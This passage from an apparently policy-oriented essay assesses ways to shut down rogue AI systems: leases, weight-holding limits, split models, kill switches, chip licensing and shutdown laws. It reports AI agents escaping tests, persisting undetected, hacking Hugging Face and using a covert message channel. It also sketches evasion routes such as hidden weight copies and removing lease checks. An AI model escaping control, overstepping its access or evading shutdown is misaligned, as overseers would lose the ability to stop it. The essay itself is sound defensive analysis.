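Containing the system later only delays it, because Gruetzemacher says that restoring power and networks before removing the copies "essentially resets the clock". The system might have prepared for containment by hiding parts of its weights on consumer devices, along with a program to restart it once the emergency measures ended. Gruetzemacher would use hunter programs mainly at this stage, because they can't cut off a system's power or connections as quickly as containment can.

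The safest course would be to keep the networks disconnected until new equipment had replaced the old, but Gruetzemacher considers this unlikely. Pressure to end a shutdown early grows with the harm it does. A worldwide search would presumably take much longer than the six days OpenAI needed to find a last running copy on its own machines, and few governments could keep the internet or the power grid off for that long.

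The framework doesn't include estimates of how often any of these measures would work, and it doesn't cover how officials would detect an incident and confirm what was happening. Gruetzemacher names the lack of a plan for international coordination as one of the framework's main limitations.

### Cheaper measures and shared assumptions

Vermeer is pessimistic about measures with worldwide reach. But if officials know which data centres a system is running in, Vermeer thinks cutting their power would probably be better than using an electromagnetic pulse.

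In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined whether American authorities could cut power to a rogue AI system. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, but found that neither federal nor state officials could carry one out both quickly and lawfully. If a company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Even with a court order, they might not be able to locate the system, and backup power kept data centres running on two recent occasions when they lost their grid connection.

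Leaving out local measures therefore makes the outlook seem worse than it is, but those measures aren't ready to use either. Governments could fix the legal problems in advance, which would be much easier than removing the internet's redundancy. Colgan and colleagues say current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

The assessments are also less independent than they look. Vermeer helped write the report on the RAND exercise. Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and builds on its findings, and *The Closing Window* cites the same paper on extreme countermeasures. Vermeer also thanks colleagues Anjay Friedman and Henry Wu, who helped write another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025).

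Such overlap is normal in a small field, but it makes agreement between these authors weaker evidence than agreement between strangers. If one of them is wrong about what a rogue AI system could do, such as how easily it could find new routes through a damaged internet, the others may be wrong in the same way.

### Could a system spread that far?

No AI system is known to have spread in the way these assessments assume. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes a full escape, which remains hypothetical, from breaking into other computers and out of test environments, both of which AI agents have already done.

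An agent's program usually runs on different servers from the model, so an agent can break into a company on the other side of the world while the model's weights stay in the developer's data centre. For this reason, a contributor to the forum discussion *But have the weights left the server* thinks it unlikely that the weights escaped in the case discussed there. As long as the weights stay in the data centre, the developer can halt every agent by shutting down the model.

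The strongest reason to doubt that an AI could spread worldwide is that the most capable models depend on large data centres, most of which belong to a few companies. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike made an early version of this argument, quoted in *Linkpost for Jan Leike on self exfiltration*. He argued that an escaped model would need a great many GPUs and world-class research skills to keep improving. Without them, it would fall behind newer models and gradually lose influence.

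The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, added that AI systems had shown the ability to persist despite shutdown attempts only in certain laboratory settings, and that they could not yet operate on their own long enough to escape human control. Events that summer weakened the second point, since OpenAI's agents were active for more than three weeks between the first alert and their shutdown.

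The argument about data centres is also much stronger for training a model than for running one. *The Closing Window* points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs can run on a few. A terabyte of weights fits in the memory of two standard servers with eight H100s each. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) lists obtaining the weights and finding enough specialised hardware as the main additional barriers for a rogue frontier system, but predicts that both will fall as smaller models improve.

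There is good reason to doubt that thousands of copies could run unnoticed for long, because the owners of the machines would probably miss the computing power. This argument is much weaker for an AI running on only two servers.

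## Design choices that keep shutdown possible

Hidden copies on other people's machines are the hardest to stop, and a company can do much to prevent them before it releases a model. The company decides how many places hold the weights, whether a copy can keep running without anyone's approval, and when software may move work to another provider. Governments can regulate those decisions, as well as chips and data centers. Nobody appears to have published a test of these designs on a large commercial model, so most of the figures here are calculated rather than measured.

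### Leases: copies that stop unless somebody renews them

A *lease* is a permission to run that expires unless renewed. Each replica regularly asks a licence server for a new lease, and receives a signed message with an expiry time. The software that runs the model checks the signature and the time, and stops the model when the lease runs out. To shut down the whole system, officials only have to make the server stop signing new leases.

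An ordinary shutdown fails if the stop command misses one copy, but with leases, even a copy that everybody has forgotten stops. An incomplete inventory therefore no longer limits the chance of a complete shutdown, as it did in the earlier example, where the limit was 37%. Leases also improve the inventory, since every running copy has to contact the server.

A 24-hour lease might have stopped the copy that OpenAI missed for six days in July 2026. The copy would have shut down within one day if its software enforced the lease and staff had ended renewals for the whole family of models.

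A short lease stops the system quickly, but a brief outage of the licence server then takes the whole service down. The table assumes that each replica renews its lease whenever a tenth of its term has passed.

| Lease length | Longest server outage that stops no copies | Time until the last copy stops after renewals end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 9 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 54 minutes | 1 hour |
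| 6 hours | 5 hours 24 minutes | 6 hours |
| 24 hours | 21 hours 36 minutes | 24 hours |

A three-hour outage of the licence server, about as long as Amazon's database was down in October 2025, would stop every copy with a one-hour lease but none with a six-hour lease.

Adding licence servers can make outages rarer, but it can also make shutdown harder again. If a replica needs a signature from only one of five servers, officials have to stop all five to shut it down. If it needs all five signatures, officials only have to stop one server, but a single breakdown will also shut the replica down. The next table is based on each server being down 1% of the time, independently of the others.

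| Signatures needed from five servers | Servers that must refuse to stop every copy | Chance that too few servers are working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 3 | 3 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 in 20 |

Requiring three signatures seems a sensible compromise, especially if five separate organisations run the servers. No single organisation could then shut down the service, and a thief would need three signing keys to keep a forbidden copy running. Attackers could still take the service down by flooding three of the servers with traffic until replicas could no longer renew their leases.

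The biggest weakness of a lease is that the check enforcing it is ordinary software. Whoever runs the copy can delete the check or set the machine's clock back, and the weights file works just as well without the check. A software lease therefore stops copies that a cooperative operator has lost track of, but not a stolen copy.

A lease can bind an unwilling operator only if somebody else enforces it. A cloud company can close an account when its lease expires, and an outside service can reject an expired login. This works as long as the copy can't get the same computing power or service from another supplier.

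### Limiting who holds the weights

Each organisation that stores a model's weights adds to the risk that they leak. If each has a 1% chance of leaking a copy in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with five organisations and 18% with twenty. Keeping the weights in fewer places also reduces the number of places that must be cut off to shut the model down.

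Limiting how fast data can leave a site makes the weights slower to steal. Sending one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second (Mb/s) and about nine days at 10 Mb/s. The limit gives staff more time to notice a theft and lowers *b*, the rate at which new copies appear, at least for copies that start from that site.

A text service could probably run within a 100 Mb/s limit, which allows roughly three million tokens a second at about four bytes per token. Images and video need far more bandwidth.

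The limit has to apply to the combined traffic leaving a site. If ten servers can each send 100 Mb/s, they can each send a tenth of the weights and finish in just over two hours. A thief could also hide the transfer among ordinary traffic by using 1% of the allowance for three months, so the operator also needs to track the total amount sent to each destination. A limit on network traffic doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

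The same limit slows the company's own work. If a data centre burned down, sending the weights to a new site would take almost a day. The company could exempt its own transfers, but a thief would then try to get the exemption.

None of these measures helps with *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, because leases and data limits can't recall a published file. A developer can avoid the problem only before publication, by offering access through its own servers instead. But then outside researchers can't study the weights, and users have to rely on the company. Perez found no AI law addressed to the websites that distribute models. Once a model is public, officials can act only against particular machines and accounts.

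### Dividing the model between sites

Running a model at several sites normally makes it harder to stop because each site has a complete replica. An operator could instead split a single replica's shards among the sites. The model could then run only with every site connected, so cutting off any one of them would halt it.

Splitting a model across sites, instead of keeping a full replica at each, greatly improves the odds of a shutdown. Suppose officials have a 90% chance of shutting down each of three sites, independently. If every site has a full replica, they must shut down all three to stop the model, which they manage 73% of the time. If each site has a different third of the model, shutting down any one of them is enough, and the chance of success rises to 99.9%.

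Commercial operators have good reasons not to divide a model across three sites. If each site is independently down 1% of the time, the divided model is unavailable about 3% of the time, while three full replicas would all be down only one millionth of the time. The divided model is also slow, because every token must pass through all three sites. If each of the three hops takes 28 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer takes 84 seconds longer.

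Dividing the model also lets each site shut down the service on its own. Three governments that distrust one another might like that, but any of them could do it over an unrelated dispute.

Dividing the model among sites works only as long as nobody puts the pieces together. A site that lacks two-thirds of a one-terabyte model could receive the rest in about 15 hours at 100 Mb/s. The operator will also want a backup in case one site is destroyed, and a complete backup in one place would undo the division. Even if the operator divides the backup too, the cluster that trained the model may still have all of it.

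### A second stop with different weaknesses

The control plane is usually the best way to stop every official replica. In the earlier example, a shared mechanism that works 90% of the time, with a hundred separate shutoffs as a fallback, gave a 94% chance of a complete stop. Adding a second shared mechanism that works 90% of the time raises this to more than 99%, if the two mechanisms fail independently.

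To be close to independent, the levers need different software, login systems, networks and staff. For example, one could be a command from the company's headquarters and the other a switch at each site that cuts off the machines running the model. Local staff would operate the switch with a physical key after a call from someone on a printed list. Using the switches takes one call per site instead of a single command, but they still work if the company's login system is down. Gruetzemacher recommends similar controls for energy infrastructure, so that people can physically shut it down quickly.

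The staff who receive the call need a way to check that it is genuine. Perez cites a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an AI agent's owner. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and give him its administrator rights. Perez concludes that the system that checks a stop order and the one that carries it out should both be independent of the agent.

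Having two levers also increases the number of mistaken stops. If someone mistakenly uses each lever once every ten years, the service goes down once every five years on average. Requiring both levers would prevent most mistaken stops, but then the shutdown would fail whenever either lever failed.

Cutting the power also stops everything else on the same circuit, and Perez warns that it may destroy the logs that investigators need. A switch that disconnects only the model's machines from the network would do less harm, but the machines would keep running.

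### Tracking what an agent has started

An AI agent can start other agents, rent servers and schedule tasks for later. Stopping the original agent may leave all of these running. To stop them too, the operator needs a record of which process started which, so that the stop order can be sent to each one.

Small gaps in this record can hide many processes. Suppose an agent starts five others, each of those starts five more, and each of those starts another five. That makes 155 processes besides the original. If the system records each start 99% of the time, the chance that it records all of them is only 21%. A missing record for one of the first five can hide a branch of 31 processes.

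If every new process needs a lease that ends no later than its parent's, ending the original agent's lease eventually stops everything it started, including processes missing from the record. Somebody still has to enforce the leases on each machine or account.

Some companies already sell tools for shutting down AI agents. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account, and it blocks the login credentials the agent needs. The company says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that presumably applies only to credentials the product tracks.

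Tracking gets harder when the agents belong to many owners. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) warns that central oversight of very large groups of agents may not be possible. It proposes keeping such agents in a controlled environment where they can reach outside data only through approved gateways, and people check actions such as payments before they take effect. A gateway would be a useful place to cut off access, because many agents depend on it.

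Human checks would be slow at the scale of recent incidents, though. According to an investigation that Perez cites, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Reading them at ten seconds each would take a person 194 hours. The agents sent the messages through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. A gateway that controlled only their internet access would have missed this channel.

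### Asking a person before changing provider

With automatic failover between cloud providers, officials have to stop a model at every provider at once. If they stop it at one of five providers, the software starts more replicas at the other four. By the time officials reach the last provider, the first may be running the model again.

An operator could keep automatic failover within each provider but require a person's approval before moving work to another provider. Officials would still have to stop the model at all five companies, but they could do so one at a time and repeat any attempt that failed. If each attempt independently has a 99% chance of success, allowing one retry per company raises the chance of stopping all five from 95% to 99.95%.

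Requiring a person to approve each move to another provider reduces availability only slightly. Suppose a provider has one 14-hour outage a year, and a person takes 30 minutes to approve a move. The service loses 30 minutes, or 0.006% of the year. With no failover, it would lose all 14 hours, or 0.16%. Individual machines fail much more often than whole providers, so waiting for a person each time a machine failed would cause far more downtime.

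The failover software also needs to tell an ordered shutdown from a breakdown, which the system that Cao and colleagues built did not do. Before starting any replica, the software could check for a signed notice that the model must not run. Officials would publish this notice before stopping the replicas.

A rule requiring approval for failover works only if the operator keeps it, and engineers under pressure to restore a service may switch automatic failover back on. An agent that can open its own cloud accounts could also keep running without the company's failover software.

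### Practising the shutdown

A company can't know that its stop command works without testing it. A test can reveal an expired password, a forgotten cloud account or a replica that still answers requests after the control plane has reported it as stopped. Since the software changes often, the company also needs to repeat the test after major updates.

Shutdown drills are better at finding faults than at proving that none are left. If a company runs a full shutdown every month for a year and all twelve work, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 drills without a failure. These figures also assume that a real emergency resembles the drills, but an attacker or a misbehaving agent might have disabled part of the shutdown system first.

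Stopping the whole service for an hour every month would take it offline for about 0.14% of the year. A less disruptive option is to stop one region at a time while the others serve its users, but this drill never tests whether the company can stop everything. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* (2022), which Perez reviews, asks developers to state how long it takes to turn off a feature at every endpoint. That time would be worth measuring in a drill.

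People also need to practice deciding to shut a system down. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 in which an escalator near Boston trapped a man by his clothing. For more than twenty minutes, riders walked past a marked stop button that anyone could use, and the man later died. Deciding to stop an AI service used by millions of people is much harder, and in June 2026 OpenAI's staff decided that an alert didn't justify stopping a test. A useful drill would therefore require staff to decide whether to shut the system down when the evidence is incomplete and some senior staff are unavailable.

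Officials will also hesitate if hospitals or banks can't manage without the system. Perez would require such institutions to keep minimum services, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments, running during an interruption. Gruetzemacher similarly argues for protecting supplies of food, medicine and power. Leaders are more likely to order an emergency shutdown in time if they know the harm will be manageable.

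### Declared sites and licensed chips

Governments could also track the hardware, which would help with copies whose operators refuse to cooperate, since even a stolen model needs somewhere to run. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis grade the options high, medium or low. "High" means that no technical obstacle remains, "medium" that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" that not even a working prototype exists. They call these grades preliminary, and they mainly had in mind a general halt to dangerous AI work, not stopping one system.

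| Measure | Technical readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centres periodically | High |
| Controls at data centres, such as switches that disable chips | High |
| Restricting the release of open-weight models | High |
| Concentrating AI chips in a few declared data centres | Medium |
| Securing model weights | Medium |
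| Chips that report their own location | Low |
| Chips that enforce limits on their own use | Low |
| Models that run only on particular hardware | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Low |

Most of the measures with high grades rely on people and paperwork. They could give officials a list of buildings and chips, which outsiders now lack for more than half of the world's AI computing power. A government with political support could start on them soon, and the paper recommends starting early because tracking gets harder as chips spread. However, the list wouldn't show which model the chips are running.

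Running AI systems only in declared data centres could make shutdown easier by reducing the number of sites that have to be shut down. But an attack on one large site could interrupt many unrelated services, and a government with inspectors in every data centre could misuse that access.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a Center for a New American Security report that Perez quotes, proposes a security module that links a chip's operation to "a periodically renewed license key". Without a new key, the chip stops working. This is a lease that the machine's owner can't remove just by editing software. It would also stop chips missing from the official list, because nobody would renew their keys.

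In the simplest version of such a licence, the chip can't detect what it is running, so withholding a key from a cloud data centre would stop every customer's work on those chips. Officials who wanted to stop only one model would still have to find where it was running.

The power to renew the keys could also be misused. A government that controlled them could switch off data centres in other countries, and a thief who stole the signing keys might be able to do the same. Splitting the keys between several organisations, as with software leases, would reduce both risks. Perez adds that how well a licence works depends on the evidence available to whoever decides on renewal.

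The idea is still a proposal. In September 2026, Axios reported that versions of the technology already existed but, according to the Center, would need strengthening against determined attempts to get around them. This may be consistent with the low grade in the table, since a chip can have some of the parts without a complete system that resists its owner's attempts to bypass it. In October, Perez found no AI law in force that covers the operation of the chips. Export controls restrict who can buy them but don't cover what happens after the sale.

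Even a perfect licence would take years to matter, because it would not cover chips that people already own. Suppose the world's AI computing power triples every year and every new chip needs a licence. After two years, older chips would make up only a ninth of the total. But if they equalled 20 million H100s, the world's total at the end of 2025, they could still run about 300,000 replicas that each needed 64 H100s. Countries would also have to agree to put the module in all advanced chips, and a compressed model could still run on gaming cards.

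### What the law requires

A shutdown mechanism that works technically still needs someone with the authority to use it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the term "Off Switch" for all the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI on demand. The legal means are limited. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven have binding requirements about stopping.

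| Law | What it can stop | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems in use, and the sale or supply of AI systems and models | The provider builds in a stop, and the organisation using the system must suspend it if it seems dangerous. Authorities can restrict supply |
| Korea's informatization law | Systems in use | The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown |
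| Vietnam's AI law | Systems in use | Developers and providers after a serious incident, or a government agency |
| Korea's AI law | Services that break safety duties | A minister, after an investigation |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Illegal content, or the whole service | The provider or regulators |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | Services that pose a major security threat | The provider or regulators |
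| California's AI Transparency Act | Use by a licensee that has removed the ability to label AI content | The provider, within 96 hours |

The EU provision comes closest to a literal off switch. Article 14 requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. The supplier must build this in, but the law doesn't give any public authority the power to use it or define a safe state.

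The button may also stop only one organisation's use of a model, while replicas keep serving thousands of others. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such an order would affect far more of the model's users, but it controls whether the model is available on the market, and the law has no emergency procedure for using it against the companies that run the servers.

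None of the forty instruments in force covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, which are three of the six places where Perez thinks someone could halt an agent. Perez proposes requiring whoever controls each place to maintain a way to stop the system there and to use it when ordered. The companies involved would agree on a joint plan before deployment. In the earlier calculations, these measures would raise the chance that each cut works and give officials other options when one fails.

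Perez illustrates the alternative with Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. Security companies and the organisations that manage internet domains worked together voluntarily to contain it. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

Perez would also give an agency emergency power over companies such as cloud providers. To limit abuse, each order would have to state its reasons, name the activity to be stopped and expire after a short time unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. The order would work like a lease, except that the AI system could start again, rather than stop, when the order expired. That is the right default if the order was a mistake, but a dangerous one if officials are still searching for copies.

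The United States has no comparable law. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop or shut down their systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new Congress begins in January.

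The bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. After certain serious incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow down or stop its system. The company would have to confirm that it had done so, and the department would then have to verify this, for example by inspecting the site. Verification matters because a company can miss a copy, as OpenAI did. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

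The U.S. House of Representatives bill includes protection against misuse. An order has to be proportionate, and the company can ask the department to reconsider and can go to a federal appeals court. But the order stays in force in the meantime and has no expiry date. If the department doesn't answer a request to reconsider within five days, the request counts as refused.

The bill would leave many copies out of reach. It exempts anyone who runs a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes, which would include many users of open-weight models. A criminal with a stolen copy is unlikely to meet the revenue threshold or obey an order. Perez points out that the orders would go to the company operating the system, not to the cloud providers or gateways it depends on.

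The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, although Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the test exclusion no longer applied once the agents had reached the open internet, since the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. The requirement that the company offer the system to others would still apply.
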